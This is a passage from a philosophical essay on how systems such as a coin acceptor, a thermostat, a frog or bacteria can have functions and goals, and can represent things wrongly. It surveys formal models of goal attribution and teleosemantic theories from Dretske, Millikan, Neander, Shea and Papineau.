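|---|---|---|---|---|
| All US quarters | Detect US quarters | 1 | 0 | Accept |
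| All quarter-balboas | Detect quarter-balboas | 1 | 0 | Accept |
| Nine quarters to one balboa | Detect US quarters | 0.9 | 0.1 | Accept |
| Nine quarters to one balboa | Detect quarter-balboas | 0.1 | 0.9 | Reject |

As a detector of US quarters, the device fails with one matching disc in ten when the coins are mixed, even though its policy is still the best its sensors allow. A device that rejected every matching disc would have a bad policy, yet it would succeed whenever the disc was a balboa. Failing is therefore different from having a bad policy. An owner who accepts a few slugs because a finer sensor would cost too much is relying on this difference.

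Accepting matching discs is optimal for a balboa detector only if at least half of those discs are balboas. A theorist watching the machine in the United States can therefore describe it either as wanting US quarters and correctly believing that most matching discs are quarters, or as wanting balboas and wrongly believing that they are common. The first description is more useful to anyone who knows what coins Americans carry, but both are permissible, because permissibility doesn't depend on which coins are actually in use.

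Requiring at least one success would be a very lenient standard for a year's trading, since one correct acceptance would meet it. The theorist can make the standard stricter by supposing that the environment gives a single success signal, after a thousand acceptances, and only if no more than thirty were wrong.

The model is harder to apply to broken devices. A jammed two-bitser rejects everything. When nine in ten matching discs are quarters, that is not the best policy for detecting US quarters, so the theorist can't attribute both that goal and accurate beliefs to the device. But rejecting everything is optimal for a device that believes most matching discs are slugs, so the theorist can describe the fault as a false belief.

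McGregor and colleagues allow for a system's limitations by asking whether its policy is the best within some restricted class of policies. This doesn't help with the jammed device. If the device can only reject, the class contains only one policy, which is then the best for any goal. To say that the device is failing to perform its function, an observer has to compare it with the same device when it isn't jammed, and the model doesn't require that comparison.

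### Every system has an interpretation

McGregor and colleagues show that every system, not just animals and robots, has at least one permissible interpretation under which it behaves as if it had goals, though that interpretation may be trivial. In their "doom" environment, for example, every policy has no chance of success, so every policy is optimal. An observer can therefore describe any system, whether a falling stone or a chess champion, as doing its best in a situation where it cannot succeed.

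An interpretation is more informative if only one policy is optimal for it, because someone who knows the goal and the beliefs can then work out exactly what the system will do. A system has an interpretation of this kind if and only if it is deterministic, meaning it never acts at random.

A system that acts at random can't be the only best policy by a given standard of success. Suppose a device accepts a matching disc with probability 0.7 and otherwise rejects it. If always accepting would succeed with probability *a* and always rejecting with probability *r*, the device succeeds with probability 0.7*a* + 0.3*r*. This is a weighted average of *a* and *r*, so it can't be higher than both, and at least one of these two policies does as well as the device or better.

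McGregor and colleagues construct an environment that tests for a given deterministic policy. At each step it produces a random sensor value and has a three-in-four chance of signalling success, provided the system has so far done exactly what the policy prescribes. After any departure, the environment turns into doom. A system that follows the policy will almost certainly succeed, since its chance of having had no success after ten steps is less than one in a million. A system with any other policy may depart from the prescribed behaviour before it has succeeded, and then it never will. If it is certain to depart at the first step, its chance of never succeeding is one in four.

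The goal in this construction amounts to "behave exactly as you do behave, or lose all hope". It fits a thermostat and a chess program equally well. McGregor and colleagues doubt that attributing such a goal would often help explain a real agent's behaviour, and they point out that other environments may single out the same policy in less trivial ways. But they acknowledge that their model can't rank one permissible attribution above another, so it leaves out Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is more useful for some systems than for others.

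The link between unique interpretations and determinism does not always hold for systems with limited abilities. McGregor and colleagues adapt a puzzle about an absent-minded driver who wants to take the second of many identical motorway exits but can't remember whether he has passed any. If he drives on at each exit with probability *p*, he succeeds with probability *p*(1 − *p*), since he has to pass the first exit and take the second. His chance of success is highest, at one in four, when *p* is one half. Tossing a coin at each exit is therefore the single best policy for a driver without a memory, even though it is random and fails three times out of four.

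The beliefs that an observer attributes to a system also depend on the system's goal. Suppose a system needs to succeed only once. Its first step succeeds nine times in ten and leads to situation X, where action A would bring a second success. When the first step fails, it leads to situation Y, where only action B would bring success. The system can't tell X from Y. An onlooker would give X a probability of 90%, but the system's best policy is always to do B, because a second success adds nothing. The system therefore acts as if it were certain of being in Y. McGregor and colleagues call the corresponding change of belief "value-laden filtering". It follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given evidence, with the extra assumption that the system has not yet succeeded.

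They also show that the same behaviour fits a description with ordinary Bayesian beliefs, if the environment in that description never offers a second success. Under this description, the system believes it has probably succeeded already and does B in case it hasn't. Two theorists could therefore agree about everything the system would ever do and still disagree about what it believes.

### Weighing a goal against a rule

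If every system has a goal, calling something goal-directed seems to say nothing about it. Dennett's supporters can reply that goals differ in how simply and how well they predict behaviour. Orseau and colleagues turned this reply into a calculation. In their terms, an observer treats a system as a "device" by describing it with a rule from inputs to outputs, and as an "agent" by describing it with a goal from which its actions follow. If the observer begins by thinking these equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

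probability of "agent" = *G* / (*G* + *D*)

where *G* is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over the possible goals, and *D* is its probability averaged over the possible rules. In the most general version, these averages give more weight to short descriptions, and each extra bit of length halves the weight.

A thermostat is the borderline case. The rule "if the temperature is below the set point, start heating" is about as short as the goal "keep the temperature near the set point". If both predict the thermostat's behaviour equally well, the probability that it is an agent is close to one half. If the goal took ten bits fewer to state than the rule, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 in favour of "agent". The odds are against a falling stone being an agent, because an observer who said that it wanted to reach the ground would still have to explain why it falls in a parabola,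 which follows directly from Newton's laws.

Their most instructive informal example is the policy network in the go program AlphaGo, which can play at a high level even without searching through future moves. A description of the network as a rule consists mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas the description "it wants to win at go" is very short. The intentional stance suits the network even though it only reacts to each position.

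They tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the possible rules, its next direction depended on its last direction and whatever was in front of it. The possible goals were the four balloons, and an agent was allowed some wrong turns on the way to one. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the calculation strongly favoured "device". When it went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of "agent". A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away was still classed as an agent, so the method can recognise a system that pursues a goal badly. A hundred random moves suited neither description, but the method favoured "device" with a probability of 0.92.

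This largely answers the charge of triviality. Someone who attributes the goal "behave exactly as you do behave" has to spell out all of that behaviour, so the description is no shorter than the rule. Placing the system in the doom environment doesn't help an observer predict anything, because no action there is better than any other. McGregor and colleagues present their theorem as a challenge to the hope of recognising agents from their behaviour. The theorem does rule out a sharp boundary between systems that have an interpretation and systems that don't, but Orseau and colleagues already accept that an observer can describe every physical system either way, and they call their probability subjective.

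Another path shows how subjective the choice between "agent" and "device" is. The triangle seems to head for one balloon, then turns towards a different one. If the observer allows for a change of goal, "agent" fits far better. If the observer assumes that an agent keeps one goal throughout, "device" fits better, because the path is a very poor route to either balloon.

The answer also depends on how much an observer can compute. A program that takes a goal and works out the best actions is itself a rule for turning inputs into outputs. If computing time doesn't count, an observer can therefore turn any description of an agent into a description of a device by adding that program, which makes the description longer only by the program's length. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising descriptions that take a long time to run, or allowing for the limits of the particular observer.

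### Purpose as compression

Many things with purposes, such as fire escapes, don't act, and Wentworth proposes a test that also applies to them. In the dialogue, Petersen asks whether pieces of driftwood are *supposed* to fit together if somebody spent decades collecting ones that form a sphere with almost no gaps. Wentworth replies that they weren't supposed to while they lay scattered among the world's other driftwood, but that the pile as a whole has the function of fitting together.

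Petersen then supposes that the same pile washes up on a beach by chance. Wentworth gives the same answer, because he looks for a purpose in the pile itself, not in its history. Such a pile is far more likely to come from somebody trying to make the pieces fit than from chance, and it has the patterns that people recognise in things made for a purpose. If the pieces were moved steadily further apart, this difference in likelihood would shrink until the arrangement looked random, and the purpose would gradually fade.

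He also puts the idea in terms of the shortest computer program that prints a full description of the pile. Sometimes that program has the form "find whatever scores highest on this objective, within these constraints". If a program of that form is much shorter than any program without an objective, the thing is well described as optimised for the objective, whatever its history. This gives a measure, in bits, of what Demski called structural optimisation. On this measure, Swampman's heart could have the function of pumping blood as soon as it appeared.

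Petersen objects that a rock is compressible too. Someone who knew the laws of physics and how the rock had formed could describe it briefly, yet it has no purpose. Many laws of physics can even be written as an optimisation, in which a quantity called action is as small as possible. Wentworth answers that an observer should count only how much a *further* objective shortens the description, given what the observer already knows. For someone who knows physics, supposing that the rock is for something doesn't shorten the description, but supposing that the driftwood is for fitting together does.

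It isn't clear that the driftwood passes this test. Suppose the sphere has 50 joins, and it takes 1,000 bits to describe the surface on one side of a join. Describing both sides of every join separately would take 100,000 bits. A program that described one side and generated the other as its mirror image would need only about half as many bits, and it would contain no objective. Wentworth needs the objective to shorten the description further, and he concedes that his claim about the driftwood is not trivial. His example of a neural network trained to play go is more convincing, because describing the number and size of its layers and the score that guided its training takes far fewer bits than listing its weights. Even then, much of the detail in the weights would remain as random noise.

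Wentworth accepts that the result depends on what the observer knows, since an objective is shorter to state if the observer already has a short name for it. An American has a short name for a US quarter but might need a long description for a quarter-balboa, and the reverse may be true for some Panamanians. If an American and a Panamanian examined the same two-bitser, each could find its purpose shorter to describe in terms of their own coin. Kumar welcomes this kind of dependence. He thinks there can be an objective answer about which patterns are real once the observer's starting point is fixed.

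Petersen questions instead whether compression explains why a heart is *supposed* to pump. Even if a stopped heart is well described as optimised for pumping, it doesn't obviously follow that anything has gone wrong with it. Kumar replies that hearts work for things people care about, and that people want such things to keep working. This supplies a standard, but one that comes from what people want rather than from the length of a program.

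### The choice of a frame

Even if simplicity and prediction can separate serious goals from trivial ones, an observer has to decide to use them. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no measurement of a system's agency is possible without choices of this kind. By agency they mean a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. They call the set of choices a reference frame, by analogy with physics, where a passenger may be at rest relative to a train but moving relative to the track. A frame settles four matters:

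1. **Where the system ends.** Niels Bohr discussed a person holding a stick, which an observer may count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on the activity.
2. **Whether it is the source of its own actions.** A bird flaps its wings, but a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it hardly acts. In formal models, the answer can depend on which causes the observer includes.
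3. **Which goals count as meaningful.** An observer could say that a broken thermostat whose output is always 20 °C has the goal of producing that output, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
4. **Which changes count as adapting.** A thermostat's output changes with the temperature, but the rule that it follows never does.

The third choice is relevant to the reply from simplicity. Abel and colleagues note that a goal which gives every outcome a value of zero is consistent with any behaviour, for the same reason that every policy is optimal in the doom environment. Researchers exclude such goals by preferring simple explanations or by asking, as Dennett does, how useful it is to describe the system as having a goal. Abel and colleagues consider each principle a further commitment that the system's behaviour doesn't determine. They present this as a philosophical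 argument and leave a precise definition of a frame and a formal proof to later work.

They go further when they call the choice of frame arbitrary, though different choices often lead to the same result. If an observer measures simplicity in a different programming language, the length of any description changes by at most the length of a program that translates between the two languages. A thermostat's goal and rule are so close in length that a change of language could easily change which is shorter. But if describing a go network by its goal saves millions of bits, a translation program of a few thousand bits won't change which description is shorter.

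But somebody could invent a language in which one short word stood for the whole list of the network's weights. The translation program would then have to contain the list, and the saving would disappear. Nearly everyone would dismiss such a language as a trick, with good reason, but their reason would concern what makes a language sensible rather than anything about the network. Abel and colleagues are therefore right that a test of simplicity needs a frame, even though most frames people use would give the same result for the network.

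Dennett's appeal to usefulness also depends on an observer who has a goal, because a description is useful to somebody who wants to predict or control something. If goals exist only under useful descriptions, the observer's goal needs another observer, or at least another description. Searle would end this regress at a mind with original intentionality, but Dennett denies that anyone has it.

The first of the four choices, where the system ends, affects which description of the two-bitser is more useful. If the observer draws the boundary around the coin acceptor alone, "it detects US quarters" is no better a description than "it detects quarter-balboas". If the boundary also includes the owner, the two descriptions lead to different predictions. An American owner who finds balboas in the cash box may complain to the supplier or pay for a better sensor, while a seller in Panama who wants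 balboas will take them to the bank. The more useful description in each country is then the one that matches what the owner wants, so the observer will usually reach the same verdict as someone who thinks users' intentions set the standard.

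## How a simple device can represent something wrongly

If state Q in a coin acceptor means "here is a US quarter", then Q is false when a slug produces it. Philosophers call this misrepresentation. A state can misrepresent only if it was supposed to correspond to something, and teleosemantic theories differ on how functions determine what that is.

### Why correlation leaves no room for error

If a state represents whatever causes it, it can never represent anything wrongly, as the example of the fox and the cat showed. Q would mean "a quarter or a slug", so philosophers call this the disjunction problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the problem also arises when nobody makes a mistake. If Mick talks about his childhood dog and this reminds Scott of his own childhood cat, Scott's thought is about a cat, even though talk of a dog caused it.

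Replacing causes with correlations doesn't help. On Nicholas Shea's definition, which Artiga gives in *Teleosemantics, Infotel-semantics and Circularity*, a state R carries correlational information about a condition C if, for some common natural reason and within some region, C is more likely when R occurs than when it doesn't. In the American town where about 2 per cent of the two-bitser's acceptances were slugs, there was a small chance of a slug in the slot when Q occurred and almost none at other times, when the slot was usually empty. Q therefore carried information about slugs as well as quarters. Choosing the strongest correlation doesn't help either, because Q correlates most strongly with discs that match a quarter on the properties the machine checks. Q would then mean "a matching disc", and accepting a slug would not be a mistake.

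The American philosopher Fred Dretske started from a stricter relation called indication. R indicates C only if, given certain background conditions, C is certain to hold when R occurs. In his example, a ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door as long as only visitors ring doorbells. If people began making doorbells out of nuts, and squirrels began ringing them, the sound would no longer indicate a visitor.

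A state R can't indicate a condition C when C is absent, so indication alone leaves no room for error. In 1986 Dretske therefore proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. Things can fail to perform their functions, so R can represent C even when it doesn't indicate C. Roughly, R represents C if selection or learning recruited R to indicate C and to cause some movement.

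The strict definition of indication also causes trouble here. Selection can recruit R because it indicated C only if R never occurred without C during that period. A few early mistakes would therefore prevent R from ever acquiring the content, and Fodor doubted that real creatures often meet this condition. Millikan objects instead that a correlation holds across many cases, and her own visual system can't have the function of making sure that other people's visual systems respond to red only when red is present. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, concluded that Dretske's attempt to join correlation to function fails, but that its failures are a guide to a better theory.

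### A bacterium and a magnet

Dretske used ocean bacteria that need surroundings without oxygen as a test case for his proposal. They contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, which pull them towards magnetic north. In the northern hemisphere the earth's field slopes downwards to the north, so the bacteria swim down into sediment that contains little oxygen. Someone holding a bar magnet near them can lead them upwards to their deaths. Moving them to the southern hemisphere would be just as harmful, because there the field slopes upwards to the north.

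The bacteria seem to have made a mistake in both cases. But whether they have depends on how we describe the function of the magnetosomes.

| Function of the magnetosomes | Bar magnet | Southern hemisphere |
|---|---|---|
| To indicate the direction of oxygen-free sediment | Error | Error |
| To indicate the direction of the earth's magnetic north | Error | No error |
| To indicate the direction of the local magnetic field | No error | No error |

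The history of selection doesn't obviously favour any row, because the bacteria's ancestors found the sediment by following the earth's field, and they followed the earth's field by following the local one. Selection for finding the sediment therefore brought selection for following both fields. Philosophers call this the problem of distal content, since it concerns how a state can represent something at a distance instead of the nearer links in the causal chain between them. The problem matters mostly because it also affects human perception. Someone who sees a chair across the room represents a solid object, not the light it reflects, and a theory of content should explain why.

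Dretske's solution was to require learning. If a creature can keep learning new ways to detect a predator, such as by its smell, its footsteps or the alarm of other animals, there is no fixed list of nearer signs for the creature's internal state to represent instead of the predator. The philosopher Barry Loewer replied that learning stops at death, so by then there is a complete list. The requirement also seems to exclude representations that depend on innate senses. Dretske later appeared to drop the requirement as a general condition, which left him without an explanation of how innate senses represent distant things.

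### What the frog's signal means

A frog darts out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. In a pond these are often flies, but in a laboratory the frog will also snap at pellets that someone moves past it. Some state of the frog's nervous system links the eye to the tongue, and theories of content differ on what this state means and whether it is false when the object is a pellet.

Millikan divides the frog's mechanism into a producer, the visual system that makes the signal, and a consumer, the prey-catching system that responds to it. She asks what the consumer is for, and then what had to be true for earlier consumers to do their job in the usual way. Prey-catching systems exist because they fed the frogs that had them. They did so only when there was food where the tongue landed, so the signal means "there is frog food here now" and is false when a pellet triggers it.

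The frog also needed oxygen and gravity, but its signal doesn't represent them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several interpreters explain that only conditions *specific* to the signal count, and oxygen is there whether or not the signal occurs. Critics then ask why the signal doesn't mean "food that is not infected, with no crow standing nearby", since an infected fly or a hungry crow would also have stopped the frog from benefiting. Millikan replies that the visual system could have the function of signalling such a condition only if it responded to something that carried information about it, and that it doesn't. It isn't clear that this reply is enough, because if most flies are healthy, a small dark movement makes both food and healthy food more likely, and so carries some information about both.

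Neander works from the producer instead. She thinks a sensory system has a function of responding to certain causes, and that its signals represent those causes. On her account, a signal R has the content "C is present" if:

1. selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C; and
2. where selection also favoured responses to something nearer in the causal chain, such as light reflected from C, it did so because responding to the nearer thing was a means of responding to C, and not the reverse.

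The second condition is her answer to the problem of distal content. The frog's eye responds to light in order to respond to objects, and not the reverse, so the signal is about the objects. But the visual system has never responded to nutritional value, and selection can't favour a sensitivity that no frog had. The signal therefore means "there is something small, dark and moving", and a pellet makes it true. The signal can still be false, as when a frog with damage to its thalamus, a part of the brain, snaps at an experimenter's hand or at its own limbs.

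Shea's theory of 2007, which he called "infotel-semantics", adds information to Millikan's approach. As Artiga sets it out, R has the content C if:

1. R is one of a range of signals through which a producer and a consumer cooperate;
2. R carries correlational information that C obtains;
3. the evolutionary explanation of why the system exists today mentions that R carried this information; and
4. C is the condition, specific to R, under which the consumer's response to R was successful in evolutionary terms.

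Food is more likely to be present when the frog's signal occurs, and food was the condition for success. If that correlation holds, Shea's theory therefore gives the signal the same content as Millikan's does. The table applies the theories to a pellet and to two objects that might set off the signal in a frog with brain damage.

| Theory | The signal means | Pellet | Experimenter's hand | Large, pale, edible grub |
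|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Frog food is here now | False | False | True |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving is here | True | False | False |
| Shea | Frog food is here now | False | False | True |

The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented a species, the kimu, to argue against answers like Millikan's. A mutation makes some kimu respond to red, which they enjoy, so every morning they climb a hill to see the sunrise or some red flowers. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's new state means that there are no snorf in that direction. Pietroski objects that the kimu may never have seen a snorf, and that they would eagerly walk towards a red flag planted among a crowd of snorf. On Neander's theory, the state means "red", which is the answer Pietroski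 wants.

Millikan accepts the result and distinguishes what a state represents from what causes it. Carolyn Price, who defends a similar theory, argues that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing something red. But that assumes content should make behaviour look reasonable. Neander instead uses content to explain how vision works, and according to mainstream theories of vision, the visual system represents an object's surface features before anything deeper.

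People describe the two-bitser for the same two purposes. An engineer who wants to know why it accepted a slug will describe Q as its response to a disc of a certain diameter, weight and metal. Q was then correct, because the slug matched. The owner, who wants to know how much money she has lost, will describe Q as a report of a US quarter, which makes it false. Both descriptions are useful, and neither person has misunderstood the machine. The frog's signal may likewise have no single correct translation.

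Some philosophers accept this indeterminacy. Dennett thinks it does no harm, and Karl Bergman compares it to ordinary vagueness and thinks it need not spread to human beliefs. Others have proposed further candidates for the content. Nicholas Agar combines the earlier candidates into "small, dark, moving food", and Manolo Martínez argues for something like "fly", because being a fly explains why smallness, darkness and nutrition go together. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, argues that none of the existing accounts solves the problem and offers a version of his own.

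### Alarms that are usually false

On Millikan's approach, a signal need not be true most of the time. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, discusses the vervet monkeys of Kenya, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Monkeys that hear the eagle call look up. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that most eagle calls are responses to clouds and aeroplanes. The call would still mean "eagle", because looking up helped monkeys only when an eagle was there.

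Such a system could easily evolve. Suppose failing to notice an eagle is 1,000 times as bad for a monkey as glancing at the sky needlessly. Calling is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an eagle is greater than 1 in 1,001, so a well-designed alarm could be false hundreds of times for every time it was true.

Critics have used cases like this to argue that evolution selects for useful representations rather than true ones. Papineau replies that the false alarms are a drawback of the system and contribute nothing to its success. Nanay takes a middle position, arguing that selection favours correctness in the representations that directly guide an animal's actions, but not in all representations.

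### Success as the measure of content

The idea that content depends on success is older than teleosemantics. In "success semantics", which Frank Ramsey suggested in 1927 and J. T. Whyte developed in 1990, a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that actions based on the belief will satisfy the desires behind them. Suppose someone who wants food goes to the fridge because of a belief. The belief is that there is food in the fridge, because food being there would make her trip succeed.

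Success semantics explains the content of beliefs by the content of desires, which needs its own explanation. Papineau proposes that a desire is for the effect that led selection or learning to favour it. *Explanation in Psychology* (2010) presents success semantics and the appeal to biological purposes as incomplete without each other.

In Papineau's general scheme, a consumer responds to a signal R with behaviour B, and its purpose is to achieve some end E. R represents C, the condition that ensures B leads to E. In the two-bitser, R is state Q and B is accepting the disc. C then depends on which coins the owner wants to collect, although Papineau takes ends from biology, not from an owner's wishes.

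One difficulty is that truth rarely guarantees success. A genuine quarter won't produce a sale if the machine has run out of drinks, but "there are drinks in the rack" is hardly part of what Q means. Papineau can reply that each part of a system has a specific function, which is the most immediate effect it is supposed to have. A heart has done its job when it pumps, even if the lungs fail to supply oxygen. The coin acceptor has done its job when it accepts a quarter, and the empty rack is another part's failure. This reply accounts for failures in later parts, but not for the absence of conditions the part itself needs, such as a power supply.

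Human actions raise a further problem because they depend on many beliefs at once. The trip to the fridge also requires a belief about where the fridge is. Papineau proposes finding the condition that would make each set of beliefs successful, then comparing the sets that contain a given belief to work out what that belief contributes.

A false belief can also lead to success. In Papineau's example, a thirsty monkey sets off for a stream that has dried up and finds a pool on the way. The monkey gets its drink, but Papineau says the belief has not performed its function, which was to fit the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream. That seems right, and since it was the pool that made the action succeed, the belief's content isn't simply whatever made this action succeed.

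### Whether truth can explain success

People often explain success by true belief. For example, they might say that John got a beer because he was right that there was one in the fridge. Godfrey-Smith pointed out in 1996 that this kind of explanation risks being empty if content is defined by success. If "the frog's signal was true" means only that the condition for the frog's success was met, then "the frog succeeded because its signal was true" seems to mean that the frog succeeded because the condition for its success was met. The standard comparison is with the doctor in Molière's play who explains that a drug causes sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue".

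Shea agrees that the explanation isn't quite empty, since it rules out that the frog ate by luck or that a keeper put a fly in its mouth. But he thinks it does little more than place this success in a pattern of similar ones. To deal with this, he added the requirement that the signal carry correlational information. A correlation between the signal and food doesn't depend on whether anyone benefits, so mentioning it tells us something new about how the frog managed to eat.

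Artiga doubts that a signal's correlation with food can explain why a frog succeeds in eating. Suppose two frogs produce the same signal, one because of a fly and the other because of a pellet. Signals of that type correlate with food to the same degree in both cases, but only the first frog eats, so the correlation can't explain the difference. If Shea replied that only true signals carry information, then false signals would have no content, because content requires information on his account, and misrepresentation would again be impossible.

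A response that carries information about the condition for success may also carry information about the opposite condition. Female fireflies of the genus *Photinus* flash to attract males. Females of the predatory species *Photuris versicolor* imitate the flashes and eat the males that arrive. A male's response to a flash is therefore evidence that a mate is nearby, but also that a predator is. The information it carries can't by itself explain why one male mates and another dies.

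Artiga's other objection concerns new signals. Honeybees tell other bees where nectar is by a "waggle dance", whose direction and length vary with the direction and distance of the food. A bee may perform a particular dance for the first time in history and be wrong. That dance has never occurred when there was nectar at the place it indicates, so on Shea's definition it carries no information and has no content, even though it seems to be a well-formed dance with a false message. Shea could require the whole system of dances, rather than each dance, to carry information, but he would then be relying on a rule that matches dances to places, much as Millikan does.

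Despite these objections, correlation explains why frogs that respond to small dark things eat more often than frogs that snap at random would, and why a two-bitser makes money over a thousand sales. But whether a single snap or sale succeeds depends on what was there at the time.

Artiga thinks we can answer Godfrey-Smith without adding anything to the standard theory. The successes that give a signal its content all lie in the past, so the theory doesn't define the signal by the success it is now supposed to explain. He compares this with the difference between being an adaptation and being adaptive. Elephants' tusks are probably adaptations, because they helped earlier elephants, but they have become a danger now that poachers kill elephants for ivory. So a trait can be an adaptation without helping today, and in the same way a signal can have content without helping today.

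That removes the circularity, but Shea had foreseen this reply and thought that moving the success into the past made the explanation no more substantial. He is partly right, because "the frog ate because its signal was true" still means little more than "the frog ate because there was food there, as there was when such signals helped its ancestors". But the explanation isn't empty, since someone who knew nothing about the signal would learn from it which feature of the situation mattered. *Representational Content and the Keys to Success* goes further and argues that content can explain success only if a theory links the two by definition. Millikan, replying to Shea, also holds that explaining success by truth doesn't require information, though she thinks simple systems need some kind of information as input.

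Neander's theory avoids Godfrey-Smith's problem but explains less about how the frog feeds itself. The fact that something small, dark and moving was in front of the frog doesn't explain why the frog got fed, unless we add that such things are usually food.

### Whether function gives a signal truth conditions

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin reject the whole approach. They accept that selection can produce states that respond to features of the world and guide an animal's behaviour, but they argue that a state can do this without representing that "things stand thus and so". They think the frog's signal is directed at flies but doesn't represent them as being any particular way, so it can be useless but not false. They hold that only creatures with certain social practices have states with content.

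In *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, Mann and Pain (2021) separate two demands in this objection. The first is that a state with content must be capable of being true or false. The second is that it must represent its object in a particular way. For example, someone may believe the morning star is bright without believing the evening star is, although both are the planet Venus.

Mann and Pain accept the first demand and argue that Millikan's theory meets it. They agree with Hutto and Myin that content can't come from correlation, which is a relation between *types* of event, measured over many cases. But Millikan's theory relies on correspondence, which holds between one signal and one circumstance. The functions of the producer and consumer determine which correspondence a signal is supposed to have, so there is a fact about whether a particular signal has it.

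One example is a car whose headlights come on automatically when the light falls below a certain level. If mud covers the sensor, the lights may come on at noon. The sensor's signal then fails to correspond to the light outside as the designers intended, however well or badly the two have correlated over the life of the car.

They reject the second demand. Philosophers introduced the idea of different ways of representing an object mainly to solve puzzles like the one about Venus, and Millikan offers a solution that doesn't use it. A theory of content can hardly fail for not explaining something that doesn't exist if the theory is right, though anyone who finds her solution unconvincing will still think the theory leaves something out.

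Hutto and Myin could also ask why a signal that lacks the right correspondence is *false*, and not just out of place, like a key in the wrong lock. Mann and Pain can reply that the correspondence explains why the headlights do their job when they do, but a key's shape also corresponds to its lock and explains why it turns. If the key isn't a representation, the difference must be that the signal stands between a producer and a consumer, as Millikan requires. That may not be enough structure to make a signal true or false.

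### What a thing was optimised to reflect

Demski's post *Teleosemantics!* sums up the theory by defining a symbol's meaning as what the symbol "has been optimized to accurately reflect". This definition covers optimization by people choosing their words as well as by natural selection. It also explains why a map is about a territory and not the other way round, since the mapmaker altered the map to fit the territory. Information alone can't explain this, because the map and the territory carry the same amount of information about each other.

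The formula also allows a whole set of beliefs to be wrong. A blindfolded person who thinks she is in London when she is in Paris may picture her surroundings in detail and get every detail wrong. A theory that gave her beliefs whatever meaning best fitted the world would have trouble explaining this error, unless it relied on years of more accurate beliefs to fix their meaning. On Demski's theory, each belief is about what it was optimised to reflect, even if it now does so badly.

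Demski admits that "optimised to fit" is more complicated than it sounds. For example, engineers designed coin acceptors (the maps) to fit coins (the territory), but the US Mint was also partly choosing coins to suit the acceptors when it ruled out a steel quarter because foreign coins could have passed for it.

Demski is also unsure how to define lying. A predatory firefly's flash evolved to attract males, not to be accurate. Taken literally, the formula implies that the flash doesn't mean "a mate is here", yet it works only because males respond as if it did. Demski's solution is to distinguish what a speaker wants the audience to believe, what information she is trying to represent, and what her words mean in her community's language, rather than look for a single meaning.

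### Whether a thermostat represents anything

A thermostat's sensor has to match the temperature of the room, and the thermostat then changes the room to match the dial. When the switch closes, its state therefore seems to mean both "the room is cold" and "turn on the heat". Millikan calls such states "pushmi-pullyu" representations, after a two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, uses Millikan's example of a hen's call, which means both that there is food in a certain place and that the chicks should go there and eat. He argues that if a signal's meaning includes an order for whatever effect it is supposed to have on its consumer (the system that uses it), then every representation must include an order, because every consumer on Millikan's theory has some effect to produce. That suits a thermostat but would be awkward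 for beliefs, which seem able to describe the world without including an order.

Whether the thermostat has any representations depends on how much a theory requires. Millikan's theory arguably implies that every living thing has them. Shea's later theory, from 2018, requires a mechanism whose internal states correspond to features of the world, and which can bring about the same outcome in response to different inputs and in different conditions. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes fails this test, but one that also closes them when the light changes barely passes. A thermostat that responds only to temperature seems to fail for the same reason as the first plant. Being an artifact doesn't disqualify it, since Shea allows a function to come from design.

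The philosopher Tyler Burge objects that theories of this kind attribute representations even where doing so explains nothing. We can explain why the heater came on by saying that the sensor cooled and the switch closed, and it adds little to say that the thermostat represented the room as cold. Burge thinks perception begins with constancy, the ability to register a stable feature of the world while its effects on the senses change. When a friend walks away, for example, we see her as staying the same size even though her image on the retina shrinks. Peter Schulte, who defends teleosemantics, suggests adding a requirement of constancy to the theory.

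An ordinary thermostat fails that requirement. If there is a lamp under its sensor, it cannot distinguish the lamp's warmth from the room's. A thermostat that had several sensors around the room and ignored any reading far from the others would come closer. Patrick Butlin proposes a different condition, that the consumer must use separate processes to produce behaviour and to fit that behaviour to the circumstances. A simple thermostat fails this too, because closing the switch does both jobs.

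These requirements reserve the word "representation" for systems in which it explains something that a description of the wiring would not. But even for the simple thermostat, "it registers the room as warm when only the sensor is warm" is a short way to say what has gone wrong for the people in the room.

Fodor and Searle would say that any content a thermostat or coin acceptor has is only derived. Papineau thinks there must be some original meaning, because if every state got its meaning from how other meaningful states interpret it, the explanation would never end. He stops the regress by treating interpretation as "a matter of acting, not thinking further thoughts". A monkey, for example, interprets a call by looking up, and by the same reasoning a drinks machine interprets Q by letting the sale go ahead.

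The two-bitser therefore has the same arrangement of producer, signal and consumer as the frog, but its standard may come from a different source. If its function comes from what the engineers wanted, Q gets its content from them, and a slug makes Q false only by their standard. This is harder to say about the untested acceptors in Panama City, which survived because the company scrapped only those that lost money. If that history gave them the function of detecting balboas, then Q in those machines means "here is a balboa", even though nobody at the company has ever thought so.

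## What people go by when they judge a device's function

Psychologists have tested how people judge cases similar to the coin acceptor in Panama. They describe an object that one person made for one purpose and another person uses for a different one, then ask people what the object is or what it is for. People can answer these two questions differently, and neither is the same as asking whether the object works.

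### A teapot used for watering flowers

Matan and Carey (2001), in *Developmental changes within the core of artifact concepts*, ran three experiments on how people classify objects made for one purpose and used for another. In one story, somebody made an object for making tea, but its present user waters flowers with it. Participants had to say whether it was a teapot or a watering can. Adults and six-year-olds relied on the original purpose, but four-year-olds did not. The order in which the story mentioned the two functions influenced the four-year-olds' answers, and unlike the older participants, they almost never mentioned the object's origin when explaining their choices.

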